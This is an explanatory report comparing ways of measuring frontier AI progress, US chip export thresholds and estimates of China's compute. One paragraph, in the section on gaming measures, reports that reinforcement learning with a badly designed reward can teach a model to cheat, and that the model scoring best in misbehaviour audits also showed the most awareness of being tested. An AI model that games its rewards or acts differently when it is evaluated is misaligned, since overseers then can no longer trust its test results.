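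Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's measure, while GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's, though nobody considers the old Claude the better model. The companies use different test texts, and they may also divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model might treat a word as a single token and give it a probability of 1/4, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the loss per token is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

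The published losses can't show how far China is behind. Anyone could measure the loss of a Chinese base model with public weights, but would have no figure for the best American models on the same text.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss data and compared loss with scores on the company's internal version of the ECI, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. The figures below come from a detailed Chinese account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

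| Model | Loss, on its developer's own measure | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses but score 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. An agreement among developers never to train a model with a loss below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

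The main reason is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to work through a problem in writing before answering. Loss measures the base model before this training, and Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its loss.

The pattern goes beyond these seven models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public ECI began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no acceleration in one of its four measures, which is based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of task. If so, the measured gap between two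 models depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes.

Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the index's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only as the public can use them, so a comparison between Claude and GPT models is less reliable than one between GPT-4o and o3.

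Ranking models by pre-training compute can also put a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### Less compute for the same ability

On the day of Kaplan's post, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that people had overestimated how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later confirmed that these totals include reinforcement learning, so leaving out the later stages of training doesn't explain why they are below 10^26.

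Kaplan's explanation is that better methods have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same ones. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs about a sixth as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability.

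The true rate could be quite different. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that almost all the evidence puts the yearly improvement at several times, and possibly at ten times or more. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

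t = log 10 / log g years.

That is about 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6 and one year if g is 10. These figures give a rough way to convert a shortage of compute into a delay. On the sixfold estimate, a Chinese laboratory with only a tenth of the compute used to train today's best American model could train an equally good one about 15 months from now, provided it had access to the improved methods by then. According to Epoch AI, those methods include better training data as well as better algorithms. A laboratory that distils a stronger American model could therefore seem to have improved its algorithms when it had actually improved its training data.

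Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that bigger training runs aren't the main cause of recent gains. METR studied the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR's best guess is that AI was speeding up the research. But the finding may hold only for tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

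Chips still matter. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model, but he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the compute used for experiments and synthetic data doesn't appear in any one model's total. A chip shortage could therefore do more damage by slowing the search for better methods than by making the final training run too expensive.

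On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large stocks of chips, since a small, unmonitored stock might soon be enough to build something dangerous. Export controls face a similar problem. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that whether a small stock is enough depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the methods that became available in 2026 cut the requirement to a third, another developer with those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

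### How developers could game each measure

Kaplan's second objection to loss is that a developer could easily make it look worse than it should. The developer could change how quickly it shrinks the parameter adjustments at the end of pre-training, give the model a second objective besides predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. To lower an index score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors may catch the lie.

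This argument is about developers who want to stay under a limit, but in the chip dispute many companies would rather look strong. A Chinese laboratory looking for customers has a strong incentive to train its models on questions like those in well-known benchmarks, which raises their index scores more than their real ability. It would be harder for the laboratory to make its models look better than they are if they were measured by their loss on a secret text. An analyst who wants to know whether China is catching up should therefore worry more about inflated index scores than Kaplan does.

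Developers can game a compute threshold by moving work outside the definition. For example, California's definition doesn't mention synthetic training data, so a company could use a lot of compute to have a large model write excellent training text, then train a smaller model on it and report only the compute used to train the smaller model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their work. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want to leave companies room for safety research.

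A developer can also comply honestly with a limit and still defeat its purpose. Kaplan expects that a cap on pre-training would push laboratories towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time, the larger ones behaved better in Anthropic's automated audits, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and one reason to doubt it is that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

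IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish's explanation of why Anthropic still wants a compute threshold, but a lower one. The company treated 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10^25 for large developers because the higher figure misses some capable models. He said an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on 10^26. He also thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it trains more efficiently and so probably has more models between the two thresholds. That makes it less likely that the proposal is mainly meant to burden competitors.

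A threshold of 10^25 would soon have the same problem. On the sixfold estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below the new threshold in early 2028. McCandlish accepts that the size of a training run isn't enough, and wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also disclose how they divide their compute between different uses. This disclosure would help an export-control analyst more than a lower threshold would, because it would show how much compute goes into research.

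### Operations of different sizes

Even a published total of training operations can be ambiguous. A computer can store each number in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8, and an operation on either counts as one operation. Most AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. With 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 90 days on 32,000 chips that each have a top speed of 10^15 16-bit operations a second and work at 40 percent of it. The same run with 8-bit numbers would take about 45 days, or about 20 if the chips had Rubin's ratio.

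Nesov's estimates show how much this can matter. Before the disclosure, he had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations, which would have taken the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. He now thinks that Anthropic probably used 16-bit numbers and about 25,000 H100s. If so, his earlier estimate was about four times too high in operations but only twice too high in chips.

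It is unclear from McCandlish's statement which kind of operation he was counting. The same question arises in comparisons with China, since DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training. Anyone who compares countries by training compute should state the precision along with the number of operations.

### Released and internal models

Anthropic's data include three models that it hadn't released by early December. On its index, the August model scores 175.8, the September model 181.8 and the November model 186.3. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic had no index score for it.

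"The frontier" can therefore mean the best models that people can use or the best that exist. Suppose a Chinese company had released a model on December 4 that was exactly as good as Fable 5.2. It would have matched the best Claude model on the market, but Anthropic had already had a better one for more than two months. The Chinese company might also have had a better unreleased model. Chinese developers have published no comparable data, so outsiders can't tell whether comparing internal models would make the gap larger or smaller.

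The choice between public and internal models also affects the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old speed. He thinks the internal models rule that out. A Chinese laboratory could therefore seem to keep pace with American products while falling behind American research.

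The right sense depends on the concern. Internal models matter for Patel's worry about who reaches dangerous abilities first, because a laboratory reaches those abilities when it finishes training a model, whether or not it sells access. Huang's aim is worldwide adoption, which depends on released models because customers can only build on models they can access.

### Huang's "mundane" amount

The disclosures lend some support to Huang's claim that Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity. When he told Patel this in April, many outsiders believed that leading American models needed far more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish's statement suggests that those estimates were too high.

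But the statement covers only "most" of the 2026 models, and Mythos Preview may be one of the exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. The loss data don't show whether Mythos Preview did. Its loss is 0.250, well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.279, but Anthropic could have achieved that with more compute, better methods or both.

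"Mundane" is also ambiguous. Suppose Mythos Preview took 3 × 10^26 operations, the figure Nesov uses for Fable 5, which has the same loss. With 16-bit numbers and the chips in the earlier example, that would take about 96,000 chips running for 90 days. This is close to the 100,000 GPUs that CSIS described for the largest American runs, so the amount of compute would hardly have been mundane by industry standards. But CSIS thought China could assemble that many GPUs too. If Huang only meant that the amount was within China's reach, he could be right even on the higher figure.

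Huang's threshold also leaves out the research that came before the training run. A Chinese laboratory with 96,000 suitable chips and Anthropic's methods could perhaps repeat the run in three months. Without those methods, it would need more compute for the same result, or would have to use compute on experiments to find its own. Anthropic hasn't said how much compute it used for the research behind Mythos.

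## How export rules define an advanced chip

US export rules define advanced hardware by its speed and a few other physical quantities, because American officials can test a chip before it leaves the country but can't inspect a Chinese laboratory's training runs. The government did the same with supercomputers in the 1990s and had to keep raising the limit.

### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

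The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control exports of the fastest computers jointly. At first they worked from an unpublished list of about ten machines, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold, defining a supercomputer as any machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated by a standard formula. Ordinary workstations soon met this definition, and in 1994 the government raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS.

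*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the Commerce Department, proposed a way to set the performance limit. It argued that controls make sense only if some important security problems require fast computers, countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems, and governments can control the machines. The limit must then fall between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed those countries can already build or buy despite the controls, because a stricter limit would hurt American sellers without stopping them. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military application that requires more than the lower bound. If there is no such application, there is no reason to set a limit.

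In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of operational applications, such as battlefield surveillance and defending ships against missiles, began at about 10,000. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would put the research group beyond the reach of export controls. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

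*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The limit was 28,000 by August 2000 and 190,000 after January 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average. In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

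In *Export Controls* (2000), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), was harsher, calling the system ineffective because it controlled machines one at a time. Engineers had already linked uncontrolled computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which machines needed a licence. But officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, so the controls may still have made other countries work somewhat harder.

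GAO also examined how presidents had justified raising the limit. A 1997 law required them to report how available such computers were abroad, what military uses the new level would allow and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found that the 2000 reports covered availability only for individual machines, discussed only some military uses and didn't connect them to security. It criticized the 2001 and 2002 increases on similar grounds. In Goodman's terms, officials kept updating the lower bound to reflect what computers other countries could get, but neglected the upper bound by not adequately assessing what those countries could do with them.

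### Speed, links and density

The AI chip rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

The speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

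With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832 again. TPP therefore mostly avoids the problem with training totals, in which one operation can represent quite different amounts of work. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it has essentially the same processor, though its memory is larger and faster. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 2,368.

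The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made some sense, because a training run divides the work between thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second, met both conditions. To make the A800, Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400 and left the processor unchanged. It did the same to the H100 to make the H800, which was legal to sell in China although its TPP was more than three times the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which shows that good engineers could work around the slower links.

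BIS dropped the link test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under the new criteria, which Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* sets out, a TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under control. So is a TPP of 1,600 if the chip also has a performance density of at least 5.92, where

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

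The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. National Law Review explains that BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a company divided a chip with a TPP of 6,800 and an area of 1,000 square millimetres into four equal parts, each part would have a TPP of 1,700, well under the 4,800 threshold. Each part's density would still be 6.8, so the rule would cover it.

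A second, lower band covers chips that meet either of two tests: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For some chips in this band, an exporter could notify the government and wait up to 25 days to hear whether it needed a licence. The H20 falls just outside the band because its TPP is 32 points too low for the first test and its density of about 2.9 is too low for the second.

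### What the H20 revealed

None of these tests measured memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with about 3,350.

Bandwidth matters because a chip has to read all of a model's active parameters to produce each token. Take a model with 40 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, which occupy 40 gigabytes. When it serves a single user, the H20 can read the parameters 100 times a second and so produce at most 100 tokens. The H100 can manage only about 84. With many users, a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each token takes about 80 billion operations, which limits the H20 to 3,700 tokens a second in total. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 simultaneous users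 and can eventually produce more than six times as many tokens. (Real systems also have to read stored data about each user's conversation, which helps the H20.)

The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for some kinds of inference. In 2025, someone could have correctly called it obsolete, judging by its TPP, or a serious threat, judging by its memory bandwidth. That April, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 and other chips that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

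### The limits of January 2026

BIS added memory bandwidth to its published criteria in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the way for H200 sales. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporting it still requires a licence, but officials don't presume that they will refuse the application.

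The definition of bandwidth covers every connection between the processor and its memory chips, wherever they sit, except connections that already count towards the chip's link speed. An independent American laboratory must check samples of each shipment against the exporter's figures. The exporter must also state the link speed and the amount of memory in the chip's package, but the rule sets no limit on either.

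| Chip | TPP | Link speed, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Meets 2022 test for control | Meets main 2023 test for control | Below both January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
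| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | About 900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

"Advanced chip" now has at least two legal senses. It can mean a chip that needs an export licence, or one whose licence application faces a presumption of refusal. The H200 is advanced only in the first sense. A senator who says the government is selling advanced chips to China and an official who says it is holding them back could be using different thresholds from the same regulations.

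The MI325X is under the speed limit by less than half a percent, and the rule names it as an example of a chip that qualifies. BIS seems to have chosen the products first and then set a limit to fit them. That may be a reasonable way to write a rule, but it doesn't explain what China could do with a chip with a TPP of 22,000 that it couldn't do with one at 20,919.

The conditions make it hard for Nvidia to sell China another chip designed just for that market, as it did with the A800 and the H20. A chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the total TPP of a product exported to China can't exceed half the total delivered to American customers. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its cap would be zero. BIS described the conditions as a way to keep China's advanced computing capability from exceeding America's, but the cap applies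 to each product separately, so it doesn't limit China's total compute.

Under the January text, the same buyer also faces different rules depending on where the chips will go. A Chinese company that wants H200s in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but if it wants them in Malaysia, BIS applies a presumption of denial. This might seem backwards to anyone worried mainly about chips inside China.

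### Renting instead of buying

The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits the total computing power of a group of chips, not the speed of each one. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s, would exceed this limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence.

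By the standards of frontier training, this is a small amount. Twelve million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. GLM-5's pre-training would have taken about nine months. For inference, the same chips could run 6,000 copies of a model that needs 10^12 operations a word and writes 50 words a second.

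BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share work as a single system even if they are connected only digitally. This prevents a company from splitting a training run between sites to stay under the threshold. It restricts inference less, because copies of a model don't need to communicate with each other. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres and use them all to answer customers' questions.

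It is less clear whose use counts towards the threshold. National Law Review describes access for "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests adding together the use of all a data centre's Chinese customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes access for "a" company and advises clients to track compute for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 H100s in one building, they would exceed the threshold on the first reading but not on the second.

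The rule also gives data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies 90 days to get a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule never defines "significant volume". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) takes the phrase to mean the 12 million figure, which is the natural interpretation.

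A separate test has no minimum size. BIS says a 2023 control has always required a licence when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total compute, which surprised many companies. A company renting 60 of the 100 chips in a small data centre would meet this test but fall far below 12 million TPP, while one renting 5,000 out of 100,000 would exceed that threshold but use far less than half of the compute. "Large" therefore refers to an amount in one control and a share in the other. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule, because BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access and Congress hasn't passed that bill.

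Both controls treat a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, a test that BIS restated in May 2026. An American company's research laboratory in Beijing therefore doesn't count as Chinese, although rules about shipments to China still apply to any chips sent there.

BIS also expects exporters to find out whether a data centre's customers are under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in the listed countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) argues that this stretches the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Suppose a start-up has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, but its founder lives in Shanghai and holds most of the shares. It isn't a China-headquartered company in the ordinary sense, but an exporter who ignored the founder would be taking a risk. A simple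 headquarters test would have made it easy for companies to escape the rule by reorganising, which BIS wanted to prevent.

The rule also has a large gap. National Law Review notes that it applies only to chips abroad, so it doesn't cover compute that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in the United States.

### Whether a chip limit can replace a model limit

How chip controls affect a laboratory's models depends on how many chips it has, how much of their time it spends on training and how good its methods are. People often talk as if the controls themselves set a limit on models.

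The most obvious problem is that a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. At 40 percent of top speed, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s or 217,000 H20s. The slower chips would cost more to house, power and connect, and they would probably lose more time waiting for each other, but the run would still be physically possible. GAO's auditors made this point about clusters in 2000. Goodman's upper bound therefore doesn't exist for a single AI chip. In 1995 a military application might need one computer of a certain speed, but almost nothing in AI needs one chip of a certain speed, so any upper bound has to be a total across chips, which is at least the kind of quantity the November threshold measures.

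Better training methods weaken any limit set at a fixed total. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A data centre at the November threshold could then train an equally good model in about 107 days instead of ten and a half years, provided the developer had the new methods. In the 1990s officials kept raising the limit because ordinary computers were getting faster. A limit meant to keep a particular AI ability out of reach would instead have to fall every year. The chips that China can make for itself are improving at the same time, so the limit may eventually have to fall to a level those chips can already reach.

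The best argument for limiting chips is that they are easier to control than models. Laboratories can measure chips and customs officers can count them, but anyone with access to a model file can copy it, and no American official can make a Chinese laboratory submit a model for testing. Chip controls might therefore be the best tool available even if they limit models only loosely, and a delay of a year or two could be worth having. But this argument supports only the claim that controls delay China, not that they prevent it from building a certain kind of model.

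BIS has also tried to control models more directly. It has repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. But according to a BIS explanation quoted by Holland & Knight, the new rule can apply when a customer from outside China trains "super intelligence" models for a Chinese company, or merely provides them to one. The exception for systems that only rank or recommend products also depends on what the software does. Under the January rule, an exporter whose chips will go to a cloud provider must verify that the provider won't pass on weights trained on those chips to undisclosed users without permission. These provisions restrict who may have a model and what it is for, but none limits how capable it can be.

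### Parameters or case-by-case decisions

In August 2025, during Washington's debate over the H20, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, told Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) that both sides' arguments made sense to him. He wanted people to discuss which features of a chip matter, "whether it's processing power or other features", and to agree on parameters so that officials wouldn't have to decide "case by case, chip by chip". He also wanted an institution to keep the parameters up to date.

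The January rule gave him part of this by publishing limits on two features, one of which no earlier general rule had measured. But the seller of a chip below both limits gets only a case-by-case review, and BIS hasn't committed to a schedule for revising the limits. The November rule gives officials more discretion by letting BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular items and customers.

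Discretion makes export controls harder to design around. When a limit is public, engineers can design a chip just below it, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. An official who can refuse a licence doesn't have to foresee every such design. But nobody can tell in advance what the government considers dangerous, which is the same complaint supercomputer makers had about the unpublished list in the 1980s. Publishing limits on several parameters at once might give officials some of the same protection, because a chip that is weak in every respect that matters is much harder to make useful.

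Agreed parameters would also improve public debate. Two senators who disagree about the H20 could each say whether they want to limit training, which would mainly mean limiting TPP, or inference, for which bandwidth also matters. They might find that they agree, or that they disagree about which use is more dangerous.

The supercomputer controls suggest that an institution to update the numbers wouldn't be enough. Congress had already required something close to what Young wants, including a written justification for every change, but officials repeatedly raised the limit without properly explaining which uses they were trying to prevent. If Congress tried this for AI chips, it could require BIS to name the activity each number is meant to prevent, such as a training run of a certain size within three months, and to show how many chips of each kind that activity needs.

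## Estimates of China's computing power

An official who knows how many chips a dangerous activity needs would also have to know how many China has. Published figures are hard to compare because "China's compute" can mean the chips Chinese companies make in a year, the chips installed in the country, the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, or the chips one laboratory can gather for one training run. Smuggled chips are part of the installed total, but no company reports them, so analysts estimate them separately.

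### A common unit

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total speed. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a chip's top speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100.

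Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can change how large the same purchases look. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in early 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. These come to only 224,000 H100e. But H100e, like total processing performance (TPP), ignores the memory bandwidth that makes the H20 good for inference.

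It also assumes that chips reach their advertised speed. On paper, Huawei's older 910C has 77 percent of an H100's performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered only 60 percent, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### What Huawei makes in a year

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, but estimates of its 2025 output differ fourfold. The US Commerce Department said 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought there could be up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Epoch AI's later estimate is 800,000.

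Some of these figures count different things. A die is a single piece of processor silicon, and a 910C contains two. A die also can't be used until it is packaged with memory, which Huawei was short of. "Made in China" is ambiguous too, because the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly three million dies that reached Huawei through a shell company in 2023 and 2024, despite US controls. If the Commerce Department was counting only what Chinese factories could produce, its figure and Epoch AI's could both be roughly right.

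Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would therefore produce about 26 times as much computing power with about four times as many chips. Even at the ends of Epoch's error ranges most favorable to Huawei, Huawei would produce only 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

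Epoch AI reached the 1.5 million figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the remaining stockpile and smuggled HBM to go into 430,000 older 910Cs in 2026. It expects another 750,000 chips to use slower, more ordinary memory, 80,000 to use newly smuggled HBM, and 240,000 to use HBM made in China.

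That last number matters most for judging what China could do alone. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. For 2028 it is about 11 × 9, or roughly 100. China's memory makers are catching up quickly, but Nvidia will get more computing power out of each gigabyte.

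Huawei's processors lag because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Larger dies would hold more transistors, but a larger share of them would fail. If defects are spread evenly at a rate of D per unit area, the share of dies of area A with no defects is about e^(−D × A). In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only about 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 35 percent for the 950's (400 square millimetres). This probably explains why Huawei made the dies in its newest chip smaller.

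Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. Its first AI chip with stacked processor layers is due in 2030.

Production could grow faster than these estimates imply. The newsletter Geopolitechs cites a Financial Times report that Huawei has three chip factories under construction, with more combined capacity than SMIC's comparable lines. Processor factories don't make HBM, though, so they would add little to output until the memory supply catches up. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about memory. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

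### "Nanoseconds behind"

In the autumn of 2025, McGuire responded on ChinaTalk to Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind". He argued that what matters is total computing power, meaning chip quality multiplied by quantity. He assumed for the sake of argument that China was behind by a factor of ten, but said the true factor could be closer to 50 or 100. In the December analysis, he replaced this guess with two scenarios, one at the high end of public estimates and one much more generous to China.

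| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

McGuire called 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now treats it as the most likely figure. He was probably wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two, but his conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is so much larger. McGuire worked on these controls in government and wants to keep them, so it's reassuring that it holds even on assumptions that favour Huawei, including that Huawei loses nothing by linking many weak chips together.

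Other estimates measure the gap in years. McGuire says Huawei won't sell a chip better than Nvidia's H100 until late 2027, five years after the H100 came out. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Both estimates put Huawei's chips much further behind than "nanoseconds" suggests.

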